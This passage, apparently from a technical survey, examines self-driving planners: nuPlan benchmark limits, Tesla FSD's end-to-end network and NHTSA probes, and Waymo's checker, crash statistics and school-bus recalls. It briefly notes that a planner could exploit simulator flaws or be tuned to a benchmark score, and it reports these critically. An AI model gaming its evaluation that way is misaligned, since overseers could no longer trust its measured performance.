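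Smirnova and colleagues also retrained PlanT-2 on successful drives by the planners with written rules, and gave it the signs as an input. Its success rate rose to 72.3%. To check that it was responding to the signs, they hid the signs' meaning in 580 of the test scenarios, and its success rate in those scenarios fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. In most of its remaining failures, which made up 24.7% of all test drives, it obeyed the sign but never arrived.

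A learned planner can therefore acquire traffic rules if its training includes them. Here, engineers first had to write the rules to produce the training examples. The test used new maps but the same types of scenario as the training, so it does not show how the network would respond to a sign it had never encountered. The planner also receives each sign already correctly identified, and the benchmark tests one rule at a time, which avoids the conflicts between rules that rulebooks are designed to resolve.

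### What the simulations leave out

nuPlan's object lists are much cleaner than what a car's sensors deliver during a drive. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions and sizes of objects, and Urban Driver's reactive score fell only from 67 to 64. But their errors did not include missing an object altogether or repeatedly changing its class, as Uber's software did with Elaine Herzberg.

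The simulated traffic causes larger distortions. Non-reactive vehicles can hit the planner's car if it slows down more than the human driver did. IDM vehicles react only to what is ahead in their own lane, even when two lanes are about to merge. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation had failed, for example by starting the car off the road, and in eight more the IDM traffic did something dangerous, such as running a red light. More than half of these low scores were therefore due to the simulation rather than the planner.

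IDM traffic may also favour planners built on IDM, as Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced it with vehicles controlled by a diffusion model trained on real traffic. On Test14-hard, the ranking reversed:

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
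| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Human driving should score well in realistic traffic, so the last row is good evidence that the learned traffic is an improvement. However, the learned traffic may have its own bias, because it was trained on recordings and could favour planners that were also trained on recordings. On the more typical Test14-random scenarios, PDM-Closed still scored higher than Diffusion Planner, at 90.6 against 88.5.

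Developers can also tune a planner to the score. PDM-Closed ranks its candidates with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's, and Mosaic's scoring also follows nuPlan's. This is legitimate, but part of the advantage would disappear if good driving were defined differently. The combined score can fall even when safety improves. In *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), a new diffusion planner raised the collision sub-score on Val14 from 93.0 to 94.0, but its overall score dropped from 82.7 to 81.4 because it made less progress.

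Some metrics also reward resemblance to the human driver. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimisation-based planner on 150 recorded scenes in Waymax. On the two rules that refer to the recorded path, the planner scored 10.1 percentage points below a replay of the human driver. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that do not refer to that path, the average difference was 0.04 points, although the planner did about two points worse at keeping to the speed limit and staying on the drivable surface.

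Even a perfect result would support only a modest claim about safety. By the formula for event-free miles, 1,118 scenarios without a collision would put the collision rate below about one in 370 scenarios, or one per hour and a half of simulated driving. Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions, or one every 17 minutes. The real rate could be far lower, because Val14 is more demanding than an average drive and the simulator may cause some of the collisions. The benchmark is much better for ranking planners than for estimating how often they would crash.

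## Tesla Full Self-Driving: end-to-end learning on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives directly from camera images, so the nuPlan benchmark cannot test it. The version customers use on public roads, FSD (Supervised), is a Level 2 system, so the person behind the wheel remains responsible for the driving. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service with nobody at the wheel, and the system driving those cars counts as an ADS.

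### From written code to one network

In version 12, a single network replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for driving on city streets, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) reported that motorway driving followed at the end of September 2024. When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 in 2023, he said that the new software, unlike the old, had no code for roundabouts.

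In a 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said that the network receives video from seven or eight cameras, the route, the car's speed and other measurements of its motion. Thirty seconds of this input comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its input. The network outputs about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands, and does not have to list vehicles or road edges first.

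The model has so many inputs and so few outputs that many input patterns will match a driver's commands by coincidence. ChauffeurNet had the same problem, called causal confusion, with far fewer inputs. Tesla addresses it by choosing its training data carefully. Elluswamy estimated that customers' cars supply 500 years of driving, which is much more than Tesla can store and mostly uneventful. Some cars therefore save a clip when a written condition is met or when a small network recognises a rare type of scene. Tesla also looks for moments when the model's prediction differed from what happened.

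A second network serves as a simulator. Given past video and a driving command, it generates what all eight cameras would record next. Tesla can train it on any driving, good or bad, because the simulator only has to learn how the world responds. Tesla can connect it to the driving network for closed-loop testing, and Elluswamy suggested also using the two networks together for reinforcement learning. As in Tartu, a planner trained this way could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

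### What engineers can inspect

The same network can also produce other outputs, such as a 3D map of occupied space, the positions of objects, the state of traffic lights and an explanation in ordinary language. Elluswamy said these outputs help with debugging and give some safety guarantees. The guarantees are not formal, because the driving commands do not have to agree with these outputs.

If the car drove through a red light while its traffic-light output was red, the information was somewhere in the network, but engineers still don't know why the car didn't stop. If the output was green, the network probably misread the light. An explanation in words is another output of the network, and it can sound reasonable without describing what produced the steering command.

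Elluswamy described no separate checker between the network and the controls. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems on similar grounds.

### Why Tesla gave up on written planning

Tesla used to keep perception and planning separate because that made faults easier to find. Elluswamy said the company switched to end-to-end learning largely because human preferences are hard to write down. In one of his examples, the car avoided a large puddle on a two-way road by steering through the oncoming lane, which was empty and visible for a long way. A planner with a cost function would need one penalty for driving through water and another for using the oncoming lane, and the right balance between them depends on the depth of the puddle and the view ahead. Bertha's engineers forbade their car to go more than a metre into the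 oncoming lane, and it got stuck behind a delivery van.

In another clip, the car waited for the last of several chickens to cross the road. When it met geese that were standing still, it reversed and went around them. An engineer could write a rule for either case, but probably only after somebody had thought of that case.

Elluswamy gives two other arguments for using a single network. First, perception software that passes on a list of objects loses information and has trouble conveying uncertainty. A single network doesn't need this list, although it can still learn to ignore important evidence. Second, a single network's computing time is predictable, whereas a solver like Bertha's may exceed its time limit.

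His most impressive example is a car that spun out of control on a motorway. The Tesla began braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. A company chooses such clips, so they are good evidence of what the network can do, but not of how often it does it. The arguments also support learning to plan from raw video more than they support leaving out a checker, because a developer can train a system end to end and still test its output before the car acts on it.

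A system trained to copy human drivers also copies their faults. In the 2023 demonstration, the car rolled through a stop sign, and Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of people stop completely, according to InsideEVs. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 stop-sign clips would contain about 50 legal stops. Tesla has to decide how much weight to give those 50, so selecting data now involves some of the judgement that writing code used to require.

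### The argument from crash rates

Tesla's main public evidence for safety is a comparison of crash rates. It publishes the average distance between crashes with FSD engaged, which is much longer than its figure for American drivers in general. But the comparison measures the network and a human supervisor together:

$$\lambda=e(1-c)+h$$

Here *λ* is the number of crashes per mile with FSD engaged, and *e* is the rate of errors that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. Drivers catch a share *c* of those errors, and *h* is the rate of crashes they cause themselves while using the system. Suppose the published rate were one crash in 5 million miles and *h* were zero. Very different networks would fit:

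| Errors that would cause a crash | Share that drivers catch | Crashes with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| One per 5,000 miles | 99.9% | One per 5 million miles |
| One per 50,000 miles | 99% | One per 5 million miles |
| One per 500,000 miles | 90% | One per 5 million miles |

Without a driver, the first network would crash a hundred times as often as the last. The published crash rate is therefore relevant to deciding whether to use FSD under supervision, but it cannot show that the car is ready to drive unsupervised.

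The term *h* is not always zero. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports one example. It would be a mistake to blame the planner for that crash, or to credit it whenever an alert driver prevents one.

Records of interventions are more informative about *e*, but they are patchy. In January 2025, Fortune cited figures that Tesla owners had collected. In city driving, the newer software went 40 miles between critical interventions and the older software 21. Those versions are long out of date, the owners decided for themselves what was critical, and most of the interventions probably did not prevent a crash.

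Differences in where the miles are driven can make FSD look safer than human drivers even if it crashes just as often on each type of road. Suppose both have one crash per 2 million miles on motorways and one per 500,000 miles in cities. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways, it averages one crash per 1.25 million miles. If only 30% of human-driven miles are on motorways, people average one per 645,000 miles, so FSD would look almost twice as safe.

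The comparison also depends on how a crash is defined. A slow collision may lead to a police report without setting off an airbag, so a company that counts airbag deployments for its own cars and police-reported crashes for all others will make its cars look safer by comparison. It also has to count crashes in which the driver took over just before the impact.

The American average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A fairer comparison would use the same Tesla models on the same roads, with and without FSD. Even that could still be skewed, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or at an awkward junction.

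Outsiders cannot easily check the serious cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November 2026 on federal records with parts blacked out. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, so a record that does not distinguish it from Full Self-Driving (FSD) cannot show which one was steering. In New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the same doubt remains about which system was steering.

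### The investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed. The main types were:

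| Behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Media reports | Crash reports from Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turning lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Some reports describe more than one of these, so the rows overlap. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries.

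At least some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before driving into the junction, so they probably hadn't simply failed to detect the junction. The network might have misread the light or applied another lane's green arrow to its own lane. It might also have learned to set off when neighbouring cars do, which would be causal confusion again. Misreading the light would be a fault in perception and following neighbouring cars a fault in the decision, but an end-to-end network has no clear boundary between the two.

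In December, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to find out where things went wrong. It asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state how the system classified the lights, signs and lane markings, whether that classification conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what it showed the driver. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

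These counts do not give a violation rate, because drivers choose whether to complain and the opening document gives no mileage. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the mileage. Tesla was still doing its own count in January 2026, with 8,313 records left to review by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The records came from a keyword search, and many were unrelated to any violation.

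In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April 2026 to finish its account of the crashes. As of late 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the investigation, upgraded it or sought a recall over these violations.

As part of its investigation, NHTSA is examining whether the car warned drivers and left them time to respond, since a sudden swerve into an opposing lane may be over before an attentive person can act. In the formula, *c* therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the driver. Marketing can also change *c*, because someone who takes the name "Full Self-Driving" literally may watch the road less closely, which raises the crash rate without any change to the network. NHTSA also asked how Tesla decides when to remove the "beta" label from a feature.

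A separate NHTSA investigation is mainly about cameras. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last step before it closes a case or pushes for a recall. Electrek (2026) reported that the agency has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Better planning could make a car slow down in poor visibility, but no planner can steer around a person the cameras do not show. In August 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some of the questions.

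The traffic-law investigation covers rail crossings. In August 2026, a driver said that a car running version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly hit a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). This is one driver's account, but it suggests that newer software may not have ended such errors.

### Driving with nobody at the wheel

In a driverless car, *c* is zero for the passengers, who in a Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals. Only driverless miles test the network, and there are few of them. The only available total is 1 million unsupervised miles, from remarks by Elluswamy relayed in *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy* (2026) by Basenor, an accessories seller.

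American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. If Tesla's driverless cars drove a million miles without a crash, the formula for event-free miles would put their crash rate below about three per million, with 95% confidence. That would not be enough to show that they crash less often than people do, which would take about 1.6 million crash-free miles. Showing that they have a lower death rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. The comparison may also be unfair to Tesla, because its Austin service stayed below 40 mph in 2025, and city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways.

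Crash reports to NHTSA are useful for this purpose only if the matching mileage is known. The size of the fleet is also uncertain, since Tesla does not publish it. NHTSA estimates about 1,000 robotaxis, but volunteers counted only a few dozen active cars in June 2026. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the larger number includes cars that Tesla has registered but does not use.

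The petition behind that estimate concerns driving decisions, alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from videos on social media. It lists no crashes from the alleged speeding, but it does not cover the whole service's crash record. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Its audit of the Cybercab's certification concerns whether a vehicle without manual controls meets federal standards, not how well the network drives.

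### Correcting one behaviour

Uber's engineers could change the line of code that discarded an object's history, but a trained network has no separate line of code for handling red lights. It uses the same parameters for red lights, cyclists, merging and everything else, so a change that improves one behaviour can damage another.

Correcting a network that sets off on red would go roughly like this:

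1. Use the other outputs to judge whether the network misread the light or made a bad choice despite reading it correctly.
2. Collect similar scenes from the fleet, including scenes that call for the opposite action. If every new example shows a car waiting while its neighbours move, the network may learn to wait at green lights too.
3. Retrain the network on the new scenes together with the old ones.
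4. Replay earlier failures. Elluswamy showed an old clip in which the car had passed too close to a pedestrian. In the simulator, the newer network began to move over as soon as the pedestrian appeared from behind a parked car.
5. Alter recordings to create new cases, for example by making a vehicle that stayed in its lane cut across the car's path.
6. Run the new network on a broad set of ordinary and rare scenes. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest part of developing the system, and building this set very tedious work.

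A higher total score can hide new faults. Suppose the old network passes 99,000 of 100,000 stored scenes and the new one passes 99,500. The new network may have fixed 900 failures and introduced 400. Engineers have to look at those 400 one by one, because 400 hesitant starts matter less than a single car that no longer stops for a child. They also need to keep some scenes out of training, because a network trained on its old failures should pass them, and that is only weak evidence that it will handle similar scenes it was not trained on.

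Detecting rare errors requires very large tests. If the new network handles 3,000 different red lights without a mistake, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the cars using FSD met a million red lights a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 violations daily. Tesla's fleet is an advantage because a new version can cover many supervised miles soon after release. But Tesla can detect a regression from those miles only if it records the errors that drivers corrected, as well as the crashes.

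Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there, but does not say how. A map correction may not have helped at other junctions with the same layout. Retraining the network may have helped at those junctions too, but Tesla would then also have to check everything else the network does. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the reason behind each relevant change and for evidence that it reduced the violations.

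Tesla could instead add a written rule outside the network to stop the car at red lights, much as *TrafficSignBench* added sign rules to learned planners. The rule would be easy to inspect and would leave the network unchanged. But it would bring back the separate traffic-light detector that Tesla wanted to do without, and a false red detection could make the car brake hard in front of moving traffic.

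## Waymo: a learned driver with a separate checker, its crash record and its school-bus failures

Waymo kept a separate checker, the kind of component that Tesla gave up. In Waymo's robotaxis, a learned planner proposes a trajectory, and the checker tests it before the car follows it. Waymo reports that these cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 270 times the only total available for Tesla's driverless cars. That is enough miles to compare injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not yet enough to compare deaths.

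### A learned driver with readable outputs

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described the software. Its core is a set of neural networks that Waymo trains together and calls the Foundation Model:

- A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are rows of numbers that carry information between networks but mean nothing to a person.
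- A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model and adapted to driving, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, it can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
- A decoder uses the results of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car. It also produces signals that help to check those trajectories.

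The networks train together, so an error in the final trajectory can change parameters all the way back to the first network. The embeddings also let the decoder use details that a list of objects leaves out, such as the way a pedestrian is leaning. Elluswamy cited the loss of such details as a reason for Tesla to stop passing on a list of objects.

As well as embeddings, Waymo's model outputs objects, their properties and the road layout in a form that people and ordinary software can read. Waymo uses these readable outputs to check trajectories, run simulations and score the driving.

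Readable outputs do not explain every decision. If the object list is correct but the trajectory is bad, the cause may lie in the embeddings, which engineers cannot read.

Waymo's full models are too large to run in a car, so it trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the output of these "teacher" models, and a student drives the car. Tests of a teacher are only indirect evidence about its student, which may copy it less well in rare scenes.

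Waymo also builds a simulator and a "critic" from the same Foundation Model. The simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the critic checks simulated driving and the fleet's recordings for poor driving. Waymo trains the planner in the simulator by reinforcement learning. When the critic flags a mistake on the road, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the planner on it and tests the result in simulation.

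In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued that a planner without a good critic risks "grading its own homework". A separate critic reduces that risk, but a flaw in the shared Foundation Model could affect both planner and critic. If the model gives too little weight to a school bus's stop arm, for example, the planner may drive past the bus and the critic may not flag the error.

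### How independent is the checker?

The August post describes the checker as an AI-based "independent onboard validation layer". The checker tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It is supposed to stop any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The checker is separate software, so a fault in the planner need not disable it, but its inputs may still depend on the planner. In Waymo's earlier description, the readable outputs and decoder signals that support the check both come from the model that proposes the trajectory. If the checker relied on them alone and the model missed a pedestrian, the checker would test the trajectory against a scene without that pedestrian. Waymo has not said whether the checker also has its own perception.

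The Munich method can guarantee safety with any planner because its checker follows written calculations that engineers can analyse. Waymo's checker uses AI, so to support its safety claims it instead needs its own test evidence, showing how often it approves bad trajectories and rejects good ones. The checker may also do badly in the same unfamiliar scenes as the planner, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

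Learning is still useful in a checker because some checks depend on interpreting a scene. Ordinary code can calculate whether a car can stop within 30 m, but a written rule about obeying a police officer's gesture to stop would still need a learned model to recognise the gesture. A sensible design might keep the arithmetic in ordinary code and use learning only for interpretation. The mention of "hard physics-based constraints" suggests that Waymo does something like this, although neither post describes how the work is divided.

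The posts also leave out how often the checker intervenes and what the car does when the checker rejects a trajectory. Pek's group published the rejection rate for its own checker and the reason for each rejection. Similar figures from Waymo would be much more informative than the description of its checker as "independent".

### The objection to pure end-to-end systems

Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw camera images directly into steering commands, because it is hard to find out how they reach a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried such systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argued that even the largest AI models still produce false information, and that a car cannot undo a mistake and try again.

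Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has more than 15 years of testing. Thirumalai gave no test results for the systems that Waymo rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how far short they fell or whether newer ones would do better.

Waymo and Tesla also disagree less than their public positions suggest, because both train their networks from sensor data through to driving decisions. Waymo adds a checker and readable outputs that its software uses, and it also relies on lidar, radar and detailed maps. A lower crash rate for Waymo would therefore not show which of these differences mattered, and better sensors could account for much of it.

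### Deciding that a release is ready

Waymo assesses its system against twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new kind of area or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the aim as an "absence of unreasonable risk". The evidence includes both numerical results and expert judgement. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision, and a safety case sets out why the whole process deserves trust.

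Waymo uses its crash record to test whether it was right to judge earlier releases safe enough. The record does not inform the
 original decision, because the crashes happen after the release.

This partly answers the objection that a retrained planner is a new system whose mileage starts again at zero. Waymo can argue that its process has approved many versions, which together have crashed rarely. But one bad version could go unnoticed in the total. At the fleet's usual rate, 20 million miles produce about 0.2 serious-injury crashes. A version with twice that rate would probably still cover that distance without one.

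### The crash record

Waymo did the latest comparison itself, using the crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers and colleagues. The comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
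|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. Take police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
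2. Count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi fleet usually supplies only one of the cars in a crash, so the second figure is the fair comparison.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
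4. For the "any reported injury" row, allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

The second step matters because, in national data for 2022, counting crashes gives a rate of 1.9 per million miles, while counting vehicles gives 3.3.

The fourth step accounts for unrecorded crashes by dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68, a national estimate that may not fit each city. A benchmark of 3.77 therefore corresponds to about 2.56 police-recorded crashes. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag figures are not corrected this way, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly better than they are.

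Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with an exact Poisson method for the rates and a binomial method for the reductions. The width depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo had. If *n* is that number and *E* is the number expected at the human rate, then

$$\text{reduction}=1-\frac{n}{E}$$

For serious injuries, the published figures imply about 3 crashes (*n*) against 58 expected (*E*). Exact 95% limits for a count of 3 are 0.6 and 8.8, which gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 85% to 99%. For all injuries, with about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, the interval is about 79% to 85%. These calculations treat the human rate as exact. Its sampling error is tiny because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, but the intervals do not account for mistakes in the reporting correction or the choice of benchmark.

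The reduction also depends on the human injury crash rate in each city, which varies more than Waymo's. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

Some types of crash have fallen much further than others:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
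|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The table does not show how often the Waymo car was in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks at the mix of crash types without using mileage, and covers every company that files reports with NHTSA. This method cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often overall, but its results agree with Waymo's mileage-based finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen the most.

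The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Old cars in the human average therefore explain little of the difference, although the average still includes drunk or distracted drivers.

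### What the crash rates leave out

The human benchmark covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. None of the five areas gets much snow. The traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo counts a crash only if its car hit something or was hit, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided, Waymo would not count the crash. It counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, so a crash whose report has not yet arrived is missing from the serious-injury row.

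Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not report them separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful result. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has caused no deaths.

The rates also describe the whole service, including its remote staff, maps and limits on where the cars may go, so they cannot show how many crashes the checker prevented.

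Finally, a crash rate does not count dangerous driving that happens to end without a crash, such as when a Waymo car drove past a school bus with children getting off. It does count the collision on 23 January 2026, as one injury crash, in which a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor, and NHTSA is investigating.

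### Driving past stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta, with nobody on board to intervene, came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

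NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo explained the fault in December, in a filing that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reproduces. The system had long included features to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes city buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, an encounter with a school bus could go like this:

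1. The car slows or stops for the bus, as it should.
2. The new prediction method leads the system to conclude that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The system moves the car on to clear the way.
4. The car passes the bus while the lights are still flashing or the stop arm is still out.

Keeping out of a bus's way is usually good driving, and the new prediction method may well have been better overall. The fault at the school bus appeared only when the two were combined, so a test of either alone could easily have missed it. The MIT–Cornell collision had a similar cause, except that the rules there came from two different teams.

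Waymo's remedy was to stop the system from prioritising clearing the way over staying still for the bus. A rulebook puts its priorities in an explicit order, so an engineer could check that ranking before a release. But Waymo has not said whether the priority-vehicle features were written code or learned behaviour, or whether engineers fixed the problem with a rule, a changed weight or new training. The filing therefore does not show whether written rules or learning caused the fault.

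Waymo has also not explained why the checker did not reject the car's plan, as it should have if it treated staying behind a stop arm as a binding traffic law. The checker may not have covered school buses at the time, since Waymo's description of it as testing traffic laws dates from almost a year later. It might also have used the same incorrect interpretation of the scene as the planner, or allowed an exception for cars blocking a priority vehicle.

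Waymo's monitoring worked fairly quickly once the problem appeared. Its engineers noticed in October that more of its cars were passing school buses, traced the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next regular update, and every affected vehicle had it by 17 November. The Safety Board then reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

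The release approval process worked less well. It is meant to cover safety-relevant updates, so the August release should have gone through it, but the fault still reached the public.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the correction, an empty Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

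The bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

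This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped correctly and sent a query about the right issue, but a person gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

A wrong "no" from the agent can send the car past children who are about to cross the road, whereas a wrong "yes" only makes it wait a little longer. A safer design could accept a "yes" immediately but require more evidence for a "no", such as a second agent's opinion or the car's own view of the stop arms. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB's account does not cover what the agent could see, how certain the car's own software was or whether the checker treated the agent's answer as fact.

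Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. But an audit of procedures does not measure how often remote agents answer wrongly, and the safety argument must include that error rate wherever the car relies on their answers.

### Incidents after the correction

In an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025, NHTSA's Topka noted that the Austin school district had already written to the company about 19 illegal passes of school buses (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district wanted the cars off the road when students usually travel. In one of the 19 incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

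On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and has not concluded that the correction failed.

In response, Waymo told Reuters and TechCrunch that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

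The correction may still have helped. Only eight weeks separate the first known incident from the end of the update. If there were two incidents a week in that period and the correction then halved the rate, there would be 16 incidents before the end of the update and 20 in the next 20 weeks of school, so most would still come after it. NHTSA's finding does show that the problem continued, though some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did.

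Waymo's reply is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. A car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The reply also leaves out the months between the correction and March. A better figure would be the number of stopped school buses the cars have met. If they had met 6,000 since March and passed none illegally, the rate of illegal passes would be below about one in 2,000 with 95% confidence, by the formula for event-free miles.

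### Flooded roads, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo issued several other recalls in 2026. In May it recalled 3,791 systems because cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records only an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. These changes made cars less likely to encounter standing water but did not yet change how they responded to it.

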